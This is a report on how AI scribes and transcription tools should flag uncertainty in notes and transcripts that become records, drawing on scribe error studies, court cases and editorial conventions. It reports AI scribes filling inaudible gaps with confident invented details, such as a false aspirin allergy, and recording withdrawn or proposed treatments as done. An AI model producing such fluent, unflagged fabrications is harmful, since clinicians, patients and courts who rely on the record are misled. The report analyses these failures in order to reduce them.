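# How an AI should flag uncertainty when its output will be relied on as a record

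## What makes AI output a record, and what can be uncertain in it?

AI systems now write many of the documents that organisations keep, including interview transcripts, translated letters, consultation summaries and database entries. Many of these become records. ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), the international standard on records management, defines a record as information that a person or organisation creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset in the course of business. The standard defines a reliable record as one that people can trust as a full and accurate account and can depend on in later dealings. A record can be in any format. How a record is used matters more than how it is filed when deciding what an AI should flag, so this report uses "record" to mean a text or data entry that later readers rely on as a statement of what someone said, wrote or did,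 usually without checking the original. "Source" means that original, which may be a recording, a document or a text in another language.

An answer in a chat window differs from a record, even when the words are the same. The person who asked knows what the question was and can ask where a figure came from. Someone who reads an AI summary of a meeting they attended is in much the same position. But once the summary is filed as the minutes, a colleague who wasn't at the meeting may read it a year later to find out whether the board approved the budget. That colleague will not question the model, so they will learn of any doubt about the budget line only if it is written in the minutes. Courts treat records similarly. Under Rule 803(6) of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a routine business record can, on certain conditions, serve as evidence without testimony from the person who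 knew the facts, unless the other side shows that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

Ambient scribes, programs that record a medical consultation and draft the note, follow the usual path from output to record. A clinician reviews, corrects and signs the draft, after which it enters the patient's file. Other clinicians then act on the note, and people or software copy parts of it into letters and databases. These later readers see only the signed note. Often nothing else is left, because NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals* (IG is information governance) allows a clinic to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed the summary, unless the clinic needs them to monitor the tool. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) gives the reason as data minimisation, which means holding no more personal data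 than necessary. That is a fair reason, but deletion removes the source just as people start to rely on the text.

California, by contrast, requires a written disclosure on every page of an AI-drafted police report under Senate Bill 524, signed in October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The bill's text, in the AGORA collection of AI laws, also requires the officer to sign that the facts are true and the agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. The first draft lets a defence lawyer see what the officer changed, but it is not the source. According to a California State Senate press release, the agency must also identify the footage the report is based on.

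Both arrangements depend on the reviewer, and review can fail without anyone noticing. In the Public Services Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), from a House of Lords inquiry into police transcription, the linguist Kate Haworth described a force where typists sent each interview transcript to the interviewing officer with a note asking them to check it. The officers treated the typist's signed statement of accuracy as the guarantee and left the text as it was. Haworth saw a real possibility that nobody was checking the transcripts at all. Human typists made them, so the weakness was in the procedure and would exist with any author.

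The reviewer and the later reader need different things from a flag. A flag is any mark or note telling the reader that a specific part of the output is doubtful, ambiguous or incomplete. The reviewer has the recording and remembers the visit, but she has little time. A good flag shows her where the problem is and what it is, and she removes it once she has settled the point. The later reader can settle very little himself, so he needs to know which doubts remained after the review and how far he can rely on a statement. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* suggests ending letters with a line saying that an AI scribe helped write the letter and a professional reviewed it. That tells him where the text came from and whom to call, but not which sentences are doubtful.

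### One visit, two notes

This report uses an invented clinic visit as its example throughout. The doctor and patient speak Spanish, and the clinic keeps its notes in English. The patient has headaches and high blood pressure. The doctor tells her the headaches are "probably" from the blood pressure and prescribes amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug, once a day, but a slamming door drowns out the number of milligrams. When they discuss family history, the patient says, "My mother lives with my aunt. She had a heart attack at fifty." The doctor then proposes a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys shed salt and water. The patient mentions her gout, which diuretics can make worse, and the doctor replies "entonces mejor lo dejamos", literally "then we'd better leave it". A fluent speaker would understand that the doctor is dropping the idea, but a poor translation could suggest that the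 doctor is leaving the drug in place. The doctor then gives some advice on diet.

A clean note from this visit might be:

> Headaches due to high blood pressure. Amlodipine 5 mg once daily. Start diuretic. Mother had a heart attack at 50.

A flagged one, in plain words:

> The headaches are probably due to high blood pressure. Amlodipine is once daily, but the dose is inaudible at 04:12. The doctor proposed a diuretic, then apparently withdrew it because of gout; the translation of the reply at 06:30 needs checking. The patient's mother or aunt had a heart attack at 50; the patient's "she" could mean either. This note leaves out the advice on diet from 07:10 to 09:00.

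The clean note is easier to read, and nothing in it looks wrong. Five milligrams is an ordinary starting dose of amlodipine, so the guess may be right. The clean note lists the heart attack at fifty as the mother's, which counts for more in the patient's own risk than an aunt's would. It also omits the gout, so the next doctor who considers a diuretic gets no warning.

Real scribes have made similar errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared notes from three commercial products with transcripts of the same consultations. In one chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead someone to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but two of the products recorded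 the splint as applied. Where a patient's name was inaudible, one note filled in "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the products flagged an unknown instead of filling it in, so these cases show that the products can make this kind of error, but not whether they usually do.

### Five problems under one label

If the scribe had labeled every doubtful spot in the clean note "low confidence", the reviewer would have several different problems and no hint of what to do about any of them.

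The missing "probably" is an example of source doubt, which is uncertainty that the speaker or author expressed and that a faithful record must keep. The scribe may have heard the word perfectly, so a score for how well it heard could be high even where the doctor was unsure. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tests whether models preserve the uncertainty already in a clinical document, rather than how confident the models are, and finds that language models often turn a phrase like "possible pneumonia" into plain "pneumonia". Putting a "low confidence" label on a correctly kept "probably" could add to the problem, since a busy reviewer may delete the word to clear the label.

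Without such labels, reviewers seem on balance to add doubt. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 AI-drafted note sections from University of California clinics with the versions that clinicians signed. In the passages they reworded, clinicians added hedging terms to 4,803 sections where those passages had none, and removed all such terms from those passages in 3,135. The most frequent swap was "likely" for "possibly". The measure is rough because the word list includes "or" and "if", and because the comparison cannot separate a hedge that the AI scribe dropped from one that the clinician thought of afterwards, though both kinds of correction depend on someone who was in the room.

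The muffled dose is an example of input loss, where part of the source cannot be heard, read or found. The reviewer should replay the audio and, if that fails, ask the doctor. In this case the reviewer is the doctor, who may remember the dose. Whether something is lost depends partly on who is listening. *A comparative assessment of AI and manual transcription quality in health data* describes a professional transcriber in New Zealand who missed the words "an MBA in" from an interviewee speaking English as a second language. The study's multicultural research team had no trouble understanding the same speaker.

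The statement about the heart attack is a case of ambiguity, where the words are clear but have more than one possible meaning. Replaying the recording won't show who "she" is. Only the patient can clarify that, ideally before she goes home.

The uncertainty about the diuretic is model doubt, meaning that the source is usable but the AI may have processed it incorrectly. The output can be rechecked with a second translation or a quick look by a Spanish speaker. Model doubt has no sharp boundary with ambiguity or input loss, and a system may misjudge which it faces. One test is whether a competent person with the whole source would still be unsure. A fluent listener would understand "mejor lo dejamos" after a remark about gout, but would still not know who had the heart attack.

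The gout is an omission, something important in the source that is absent from the output. An AI cannot mark it "low confidence" because there are no words to label. Yet readers draw conclusions from gaps. Rule 803(7) of the U.S. Courts text lets a party use the absence of an entry as evidence that something did not happen, provided that the organisation regularly kept a record of such matters and the other side does not show the source to be untrustworthy. The textbook section *§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records* gives the example of a stolen rental car, where a computer search that finds no rental helps to prove the theft. English criminal courts can hold a defendant's failure to mention a fact to the police against him. But as Haworth told the Public Services Committee, he may have mentioned it and a typist may have "summarised out" the remark. Readers who suspect an omission can only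 check the source, so a note of what the text leaves out is most useful while the source still exists.

### Calibrated scores and rare errors

Systems often express model uncertainty as a confidence score, an estimate of how likely a word, sentence or field is to be right. Scores are calibrated when they match actual accuracy, so that items scored at 80% are right 80% of the time. To turn scores into flags, someone sets a threshold and the system flags every item that scores below it. The flags' precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong, and their recall is the share of wrong items that the system flagged.

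In this example, 10 of 1,000 items from a clinic's notes (doses, dates, names) are wrong, and the threshold is 98%. All three models below are calibrated, allowing for rounding.

| Scores given | Items flagged | Errors among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on all 1,000 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% |
| 97% on 200, 99.5% on 800 | 200 | 6 | 3% | 60% |
| 84% on 50, 99.8% on 950 | 50 | 8 | 16% | 80% |

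A reviewer who checked all 200 flagged items would find 6 errors and miss another 4 that weren't flagged. The model that assigns 99% confidence to everything is just as well calibrated on average, but its scores don't help the reviewer decide which items to check.

The three differ in discrimination, the ability to give wrong items lower scores than right ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer, so its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. They also simulate a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it has to withhold 52% of its correct ones. Those figures concern factual questions answered from memory, and a scribe working from a recording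 may discriminate better.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is no better than chance. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared an image-reading model's stated confidence with a score taken from its internals, using the same answers. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 and the internal score had 0.92, though the two looked alike on a calibration chart. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested probes for an uncommon fault in language models. Their calibration error was below 0.02, but their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66. When a fault is rare, a detector can be almost perfectly calibrated by predicting the low average rate every time.

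When errors are rare, flagging too many items limits precision, even if the system perfectly separates right items from wrong ones. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard bound to rare-disease diagnosis. If a system is right on a share *p* of cases and endorses a share *c*, its accuracy on the endorsed cases cannot exceed min(1, *p*/*c*), because there are only so many right answers to pick. The same bound applies to flags, with wrong items in place of right ones. If 1% of items are wrong and the system flags 5%, precision cannot exceed 20%, and the best model in the table is already close to that at 16%. If the system flags 20%, precision cannot exceed 5%, however good the score is.

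Low precision is sometimes acceptable. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. A reviewer might willingly check five flagged drug doses to find one error, but might not do the same for commas, so a clinic could reasonably set different thresholds for doses and punctuation.

Precision is also a poor measure of some flags. Suppose the scribe had written "5 mg" and flagged it as inaudible, and the doctor had said five. By the definition above, that flag is a false alarm, even though nobody could have made out the dose from the recording. A fair test of an input-loss flag is whether a listener could make out the words, regardless of whether the guess was correct.

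## How often do AI-made records go wrong without any sign of it?

The clinic with ten wrong items in a thousand is a made-up example, and no single measured rate can replace it. Published figures for AI medical notes range from an unsupported claim in about one in seventy sentences to a fault in nearly every note. Both figures can be right because they measure different things by different standards.

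### Three scribes, 142 consultations

The false aspirin allergy and the patient named "Gemzar" come from a census of three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C, that Fox and colleagues carried out mostly in August 2026. Of the 142 consultations they used, 57 were recorded UK primary-care consultations with real clinicians and actors as patients, and 45 were US outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C worked from audio. Scribe A worked from transcripts and produced each note in two formats, which brought the total to 565 notes.

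A language model, Claude Opus 5, then read every note twelve times. Eleven readings each looked for one particular kind of error, and the other looked for anything else. The model proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, checked each of those 5,898 against the full note and transcript. They were told to reject a candidate if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 candidates in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several readings could find the same mistake, so the 618 include repeats and amount to between 265 and 529 separate errors, depending on how they are grouped.

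An upheld error appeared in 43.4% of notes from the UK recordings and 18.3% of notes from the trap scripts, so the planted traps did not inflate the rate. The lack of a patient record probably did inflate the rate, because a scribe in a real clinic could often look up a name that the microphone missed. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. The share of notes with an upheld error ranged from 21.3% for Scribe A to 42.3% for Scribe C, but Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because Scribe A never had to work from sound.

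The errors that matter most for a record are those that change what kind of fact it contains, such as when a patient's description is recorded as a clinician's finding. In ten telephone consultations, Scribes B and C recorded physical examinations that could not have happened. During one of these calls, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet Scribe C's note had a physical-examination section describing the rash. The description may match what the patient said, but a later doctor will give more weight to a rash that a colleague saw than to one that a patient described over the phone. Fox and colleagues could not tell how many of the other consultations were remote, so these ten cases don't give an error rate.

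Two of the scribes recorded the withdrawn thumb splint as applied, which is a rarer kind of error still. All eleven findings about it come from a single consultation and amount to about two distinct errors. Fox and colleagues named it as a new category because none of the published lists of scribe errors they drew on included it. The clean note from the invented visit contains the same error, listing a withdrawn diuretic as "Start diuretic". A related error, recording a proposal as a completed act, was more common and appeared in 46 findings across all three products. For example, an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) that the patient still had to book was recorded as done that day, and a choice between two antibiotics was recorded as two prescriptions.

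Allergies and medicines made up the largest group, with 111 findings. A clinician told one patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but Scribe B's note gave "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose. Scribe C recorded Cetraben, a skin cream, as cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

To check the panel, a physician on the research team judged a blind sample and agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings. A clinician from outside the study agreed with 12 of 12. Both samples also included candidates that the panel had rated important but then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. Either the panel rejects many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept any error they are shown. The samples are too small and too one-sided to show which is true.

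### The same notes under a different standard

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their result depended on the panel's strictness. They drew 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 judge the candidates again using the same evidence and settings. This time they told the model to uphold anything that a sensible colleague might ask to have fixed before signing, however minor or arguable, instead of rejecting whatever it could.

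| Judge and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction moved 902 candidates from rejected to upheld and none from upheld to rejected. The average note had 1.2 errors under the strict panel and 8.9 under the lenient instruction. The wording of the instruction mattered far more than the choice of strict model, although GPT-5.5 alone found fault with twice as many notes as the other strict model. Adding the second model and tiebreak changed the share of candidates upheld by only one percentage point.

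There is no independent ground truth for choosing between these standards. The figure of one note in three includes only notes with an error that two models failed to explain away. The share of notes that need some correction before signing is likely to be much higher.

The result also complicates any test of flags. Precision and recall both depend on a list of which items are wrong, and the lenient list contains everything on the strict list plus much more. If a tester switches from the strict list to the lenient one, the precision of the same flags can only rise, because some false alarms become hits. The number of missed errors can only rise too, and a vendor could truthfully report either result.

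### Why published rates disagree

The standard affects some kinds of error more than others. The strict panel upheld 32.2% of the candidates about wrong doses or measurements but only 6.1% of those about omissions. A dose either matches the transcript or doesn't, but assessing an omission requires judging what belonged in the note, and a model told to reject can nearly always find grounds to dismiss a missing detail as unimportant. Fox and colleagues audited 40 rejected omissions, and in a quarter of them the panel had found the missing fact elsewhere in the note. Some published methods would still count such a fact as missing, because a reader would not look for it there.

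Omissions therefore make up only 23.1% of the errors in the census, compared with 54% to 86% in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite for comparison. They calculate that omissions would have been the most common type of error if the panel had upheld them as often as it upheld invented content. The panel's strictness can't explain the whole gap, because products differ too. In one of the earlier audits, by Biro and colleagues, the same reviewers attributed 83% of one product's errors to omissions and 54% of another's.

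Researchers also disagree about whether to count inferences as errors. Vachhani and colleagues, a vendor's research team cited in the census, cut the share flagged on one set of notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating clinically reasonable inferences as supported. That rule might allow the "5 mg" in the invented clinic note, though a later reader would think the doctor had said it.

Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per sentence or per note. Asgari and colleagues, also working with a vendor, had 50 doctors annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations, meaning content that the source does not support, in 1.47% of them. If errors fell independently at that rate, a 20-sentence note would have a 26% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁰ ≈ 0.26), which is closer to the earlier figure of one note in three. The per-sentence rate is the relevant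 one for setting a flagging threshold, because it measures how rare wrong sentences are among all those that could be flagged. Someone about to sign a whole note will find the per-note rate more useful.

### What physicians found in their own notes

Physicians who were in the room can judge a note without a transcript. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis who used an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and produced 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. The survey covered whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included, contained anything made up, or wrongly included or misattributed something that did come up in the visit.

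| Problem | Notes affected | Share of 356 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 18.0% |
| Hallucination | 41 | 11.5% |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 | 9.3% |
| Bias | 4 | 1.1% |

A note could have more than one problem, and 68% had none. Most of the problems were mild, but 19 notes (5.3%) had an error that the physician rated as a serious risk if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes. In a case rated less serious, the draft listed the spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

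The 32% of notes with some problem agrees with the census figure largely by accident, because the physicians and the model panel applied quite different tests. The share of notes with an omission is a better comparison, since both studies counted it in the same unit. It was 18% for Taylor and colleagues and 15.4% in the census. The physicians may still have missed errors, especially plausible wrong details, because they were judging visits from memory. They were also volunteers, and most of them rated fewer than the 20 notes the study asked for.

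The scribe's vendor also supplied editing figures for 960 of the 7,545 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Taylor and colleagues did not match the editing figures to the error ratings, so nobody knows whether those 143 notes were correct or unread. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%, which suggests that physicians vary widely in how much they check a note before signing it.

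### Are people any better?

Neither study compared the AI notes with human-written ones, but researchers from the US Veterans Health Administration did. *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (University of Washington, 2026) reports that they gave recordings of five standardised primary-care visits to 11 scribe tools and 18 human note takers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was especially large for a patient with low back pain, for whom the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

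Some of the recordings were hard to follow. According to NEJM Clinician, two had speakers with accents, one was noisy, and in one both people wore masks. These conditions are realistic for a clinic. The rating scale is the weaker part of the study. It covers organisation and usefulness as well as accuracy, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a note is full of false statements. Raters can also disagree badly when using the standard version of the scale. Fox and colleagues cite a study of emergency notes in which two ratings of the same note had a correlation of only 0.07. But random disagreement would tend to obscure a difference between people and software, and would be unlikely to favour the people in all five cases.

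Doctors who use scribes rate them more favourably. Of the 141 UK general practitioners using one in the August 2025 survey behind *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 55% rated its output as better than standard notes, though 32% reported errors often or always. These opinions are compatible if the doctors were comparing the scribe with notes they type in a hurry between patients, and the Veterans Health Administration's note takers may have had easier conditions. Human notes also contain inventions. A vendor's comparison cited by Fox and colleagues found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. On this evidence, scribes look somewhat worse than a careful human note taker, and possibly no worse than a rushed one.

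### A trial transcript with the wrong speakers

Medical notes are at least seen by someone who was present, whereas appeal judges rely on a trial transcript because they were not there. In July 2026 the Court of Appeals of Indiana decided Williams v. State, a case about a drug sale that ended in the buyer's death and brought a 40-year sentence. The court found that the transcript attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the trial judge, an objection (presumably the defence's) to the bailiff, and a motion (presumably the prosecution's) to the trial court. The transcript also contained some wrong names and numerous typing errors that changed the meaning of testimony, questions or objections. *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?*, a lawyer's post on the blog Simple Justice that quotes the decision at length, notes that the errors did not stop the court from reviewing the case.

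Accounts differ on who wrote the passage. 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* names Judge Paul Felix, while Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc.* (2026) names Judge Jeffrey L. Marchal. Felix is more likely the author, because the Court of Appeals of Indiana's *2025 Annual Report* lists him among its judges.

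The role of AI is also an inference. The court wrote, based on the types of error, that "generative artificial intelligence may have assisted with the preparation of this transcript", and it reminded people who use such tools to proofread. Language Log, a blog by linguists, disputes that label, arguing that the errors almost certainly came from a speech-to-text program whose draft the court reporter failed to correct. Such programs use techniques related to those of chatbots to recognise words and work out who is speaking (diarization), but they don't compose text. A commenter on the post replied that some newer transcription systems include a large language model, so the court's label could still be accurate. A machine draft seems the best explanation either way, although nobody has identified the software and a careless typist could also have mixed up the speakers.

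The lawyers at a trial are supposed to correct its transcript. Simple Justice points out that many don't bother, that many don't remember who said what, and that a new lawyer who takes over for the appeal can't tell which parts are accurate. The transcript didn't mark where the speaker labels were uncertain.

### When the patient is the one who notices

In England, patients have found errors that staff had missed. Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, began the survey in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) after people complained to its local branches about errors in their records. It collected 44 accounts from patients and commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults. One patient, a health professional, spotted a wrong diagnosis in an AI-written summary and got it corrected after staff had called it a typo. Several others also noticed errors before any professional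 did.

In August 2026, The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* described more of the watchdog's cases. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was wrongly told that they had the condition. Another summary replaced a drug with a similarly named one. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine, and a fourth included an instruction to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

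An error rate can't be estimated from 44 people who chose to write in, and Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians do. The poll does show that patients checking their own letters is a weak safeguard. Of the 2,795 respondents with an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, though many of their clinics may not have had one. Patients who don't know that software drafted their letter have less reason to read it for a missing word.

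### Fluent and wrong

A few of these errors are obvious. One of Scribe C's notes lists a temperature of 13.7°C, which no conscious patient has. The Indiana court could spot the wrong labels because a judge doesn't deliver the prosecution's closing argument. If the software had swapped two police witnesses instead, the page might have looked normal.

Most of the errors are of that second kind. Paracetamol at 500 mg four times a day is a sensible instruction, and demyelination is a real finding. When a patient told the clinician that a pain "started yesterday", Scribe C's note had it "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026", and the added detail makes the note look more careful. Fox and colleagues expect reviewers to miss such details, though they did not test this. To catch one, somebody has to compare the note with another source, such as the recording, the doctor's memory of the visit or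 the patient's own knowledge of what is in the medicine cabinet. A later reader usually has only the note, and nothing in it distinguishes a wrong dose from the right one.

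## What form should a flag take, and does it survive copying and reuse?

Court reporters, editors of ancient inscriptions and forensic phoneticians work with sources they can't fully hear or read, and they have developed marks to warn later readers. The simplest is a bare "[?]" after a word. A reader who sees it knows that someone had a doubt, but not whether the word was faint, missing or just puzzling, or whether anyone checked it later. Better conventions include some of this information in the text.

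### Marks for damaged sources

In Indiana, where the transcript with the wrong speakers came from, the Rules of Appellate Procedure's *Standards for Preparation of Electronic Transcripts* require court reporters to transcribe every word, including false starts and bad grammar. Reporters may write "indiscernible" or "inaudible" only where transcription is impossible. Brackets or parentheses mark the reporter's own words, so readers shouldn't think that a witness said "inaudible". But the rules provide no mark for a word the reporter half heard or a speaker the reporter couldn't identify. They also allow "(inaudible response)" in some cases where a lawyer or judge refers to a gesture, so someone reading the transcript later can't tell from that phrase whether the witness mumbled or nodded.

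Scholars who publish inscriptions make finer distinctions. In the Leiden system of 1931, square brackets enclose letters that have vanished from the stone, so any letters inside them are the editor's restoration. Each dot inside the brackets stands for one missing letter, and dashes show a gap of unknown length. A dot under a letter means that the surviving strokes would fit other letters too. IRT2009's *Epigraphic Conventions*, the key to an online edition of inscriptions from Roman Libya, lists capitals as the sign for text that is legible but makes no sense. An AI medical scribe could use an equivalent for a drug name that it heard clearly but didn't recognise.

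The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), a standard for marking up texts in data files, makes similar distinctions with tags. TEI's *Representation of Primary Sources* gives an example from a rubbed page of the *Elder Edda*, a collection of Old Norse poems, where the last three letters of "daga" are worn. An editor who can still read them with confidence tags them "damage", and one who is less sure tags them "unclear". An editor who can't read them but believes a colleague's conjecture prints the letters as "supplied" and names the colleague. Four letters in the next line are completely illegible, so the editor leaves a "gap" and records its length and cause. The tags also work for speech. TEI's *&lt;unclear&gt;* reference page lists "inaudible" and "background noise" among the reasons an editor can give.

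Applied to the muffled amlodipine dose, the tags would separate four situations:

| What the listener has | TEI tag | The dose in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and no guess | gap | [dose inaudible, door slam] |
| Nothing, but a guess from elsewhere | supplied | [5 mg supplied: usual starting dose] |
| Part of the number | unclear | 5 mg [partly audible] |
| The whole number, despite the noise | damage | 5 mg |

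A "[?]" could stand for any of the first three rows, although they give the next doctor very different grounds for action. A five that the AI half heard is weak evidence about this patient, while a five the AI filled in is evidence only about what doctors usually prescribe.

Editors keep these situations apart by not letting context decide what they have read. In *Conventions in Editing* (1969), a restatement of the Leiden system, the Harvard archaeologist Sterling Dow tells editors to judge each letter as if it stood alone. If the surviving strokes could be either of two letters, the editor marks the letter with a dot, even when only one of them would make a word. Dow wants the reader to decide how much the context proves. TEI treats a hasty scrawl by the poet Robert Southey the same way. The word is almost certainly "attention", but its last six letters are hard to make out, so they are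 tagged "unclear".

Speech recognition software, by contrast, looks for the most probable sequence of words to fit the sounds, so a printed "5 mg" reflects both the audio and how likely those words were. The software may give the dose a high confidence score because five milligrams is common. A scribe that followed Dow's rule would need a separate measure of what was audible.

### Doubtful speech in police recordings

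Forensic experts who transcribe poor recordings, such as covert tapes and emergency calls, already work this way. The linguist Lauren Harrington described their practice to the House of Lords inquiry into police transcription in *Written evidence (POL0002)*. The experts write down what they can make out and acknowledge that other parts may be unintelligible. With the transcript they supply a report on the limits of the recording, which also states that any transcript is an interpretation and that new information could change it. They begin with no information about the case and typically learn the relevant parts only after several drafts, for much the same reason that Dow kept context away from the letters.

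Police employees who transcribe such recordings have no national guidance. Harrington reported that Richard Rhodes, a forensic practitioner, had seen police transcripts that gave words for passages that were too poor to transcribe or contained no speech. In one case the police believed that two people were discussing quantities of drugs, but an independent transcript showed that they were talking about how much they could lift at the gym. The police had a plausible reading with nothing to mark it as uncertain, and a fluent AI scribe produces the same thing when it guesses a dose.

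People tend to hear the words they have just read, an effect psychologists call priming, so a wrong reading is hard to correct once someone has seen it. In an experiment by Harrington's group, participants used the recording to correct a machine transcript. The speaker had said "But yeah, no", the software had written "Yeah I know", and only 40% of participants corrected it. Harrington therefore advised against giving a jury two competing transcripts of the same passage, because jurors would probably favour whichever they saw first, often the prosecution's. Judges are susceptible too. Harrington wanted independent experts to examine disputed words before trial, but offered no complete procedure for disputes that remain.

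Flags that list alternatives can influence what a reviewer hears. If the scribe writes "5 or 10 mg?" beside the muffled dose, the doctor who replays the recording is likely to hear one of the two. This matters less for the patient's relative who had a heart attack, since everyone agrees on the words and only their meaning is uncertain. A reasonable compromise is to let the reviewer listen before seeing the alternatives.

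The inquiry also heard that a mark is of little use when nobody has agreed on its meaning. Kate Haworth told the Public Services Committee that readers of police interview transcripts don't know whether "dot dot dot" means a pause, an interruption or missing words. An officer told a typist to leave out question marks, so she never used them again, and neither did anyone who joined her group. Other typists put one after everything a police officer said. "[?]" would be nearly useless as an uncertainty flag in transcripts from either group.

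Even specialists can't rely on a sign keeping its meaning. According to Dow, angle brackets in Greek inscriptions meant "delete this" for most of a century, and after about 1932 they usually meant "add this". Two sites hosted by King's College London still use them in opposite ways. IRT2009 uses them for letters that the stonecutter left out by mistake, while InsAph's *Epigraphic conventions*, the key to an online edition of inscriptions from Aphrodisias in Turkey, uses them for letters that shouldn't be there. Epigraphers can look up the key, but a pharmacist reading a clinic letter has no key and no reason to want one, so an AI system should write "dose inaudible" in words.

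### Four places for the muffled dose

A flag can sit in the sentence itself, beside it, in a separate file or at the front of the document.

| Place | The muffled dose | Who sees it | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the text | Amlodipine [dose inaudible at 04:12] once daily | Everyone who reads the sentence | Someone quotes or retypes the line without the brackets |
| Highlighting or margin | "5 mg" in yellow, with the comment "inaudible, please check" | The reviewer, in the drafting software | Plain-text copying, some exports, signing |
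| Linked data file | An entry giving the words affected, cause, time and status | Software, and anyone who opens the file | An export omits the file or a display ignores the entry |
| Covering note | "Door noise covers one drug dose" | Whoever starts at the beginning | Someone copies a passage without the note |

Flags written into the text are the only ones that reach every reader without special software. They can state the kind of doubt and perhaps a time in the recording, but three of them make a sentence hard to follow. Brackets can also be lost when someone quotes the text. Dow describes a 1909 encyclopedia article on Athenian officials in which a scholar named Oehler quoted an inscription as calling them "elected". Only the last letter of that word survives on the stone. An earlier editor had restored the rest, and Oehler left out the brackets that would have shown this. He also cited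 another editor in support who had in fact rejected the restoration. Dow thought the officials probably were elected, but the stone is no evidence for it.

The 1909 quotation shows that trained readers sometimes drop brackets even in a field with an agreed system, though one quotation can't show how often. A self-contained phrase is more likely to survive copying than a sign. Someone who copies "dose inaudible" copies the warning too, but someone who copies "[5 mg]" can tidy it into "5 mg" without noticing.

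**Highlighting and margin comments.** Colour and comments leave the sentence readable, and a comment has space for an explanation. It takes experiments to show whether highlighting helps reviewers find errors, but the colour disappears when someone copies a line from the record as plain text. If nobody could hear a dose, the software must highlight either a placeholder or a guess. Once the colour is gone, a guess looks like any other dose, while a placeholder still shows that the dose is missing.

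InsAph printed doubtful letters in green because the traditional dot under the letter didn't show reliably on screens. Its print-friendly version restored the dots, since a black-and-white printer would have removed the green. Few people who copy a paragraph from a clinic note into an email will adapt its uncertainty flags to the new format.

Comments suit questions that someone is going to answer. Livingstone Online, a digital edition of the explorer David Livingstone's papers, tells its transcribers to put problems in comments inside the file. In its example, a comment initialled "DH" asks whether "He called me over" might be "He willed in on me". A university archive also keeps passing concerns in hidden comments, according to UNF DHI's *Doubts, Comments and Editorial Additions*, but it records lasting doubts in the permanent transcription, using the "unclear" tag with a certainty level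 and a reason. An AI scribe could divide its flags the same way. The request to replay 04:12 belongs in a margin comment, and if the replay doesn't settle the question, "dose inaudible" belongs in the note itself.

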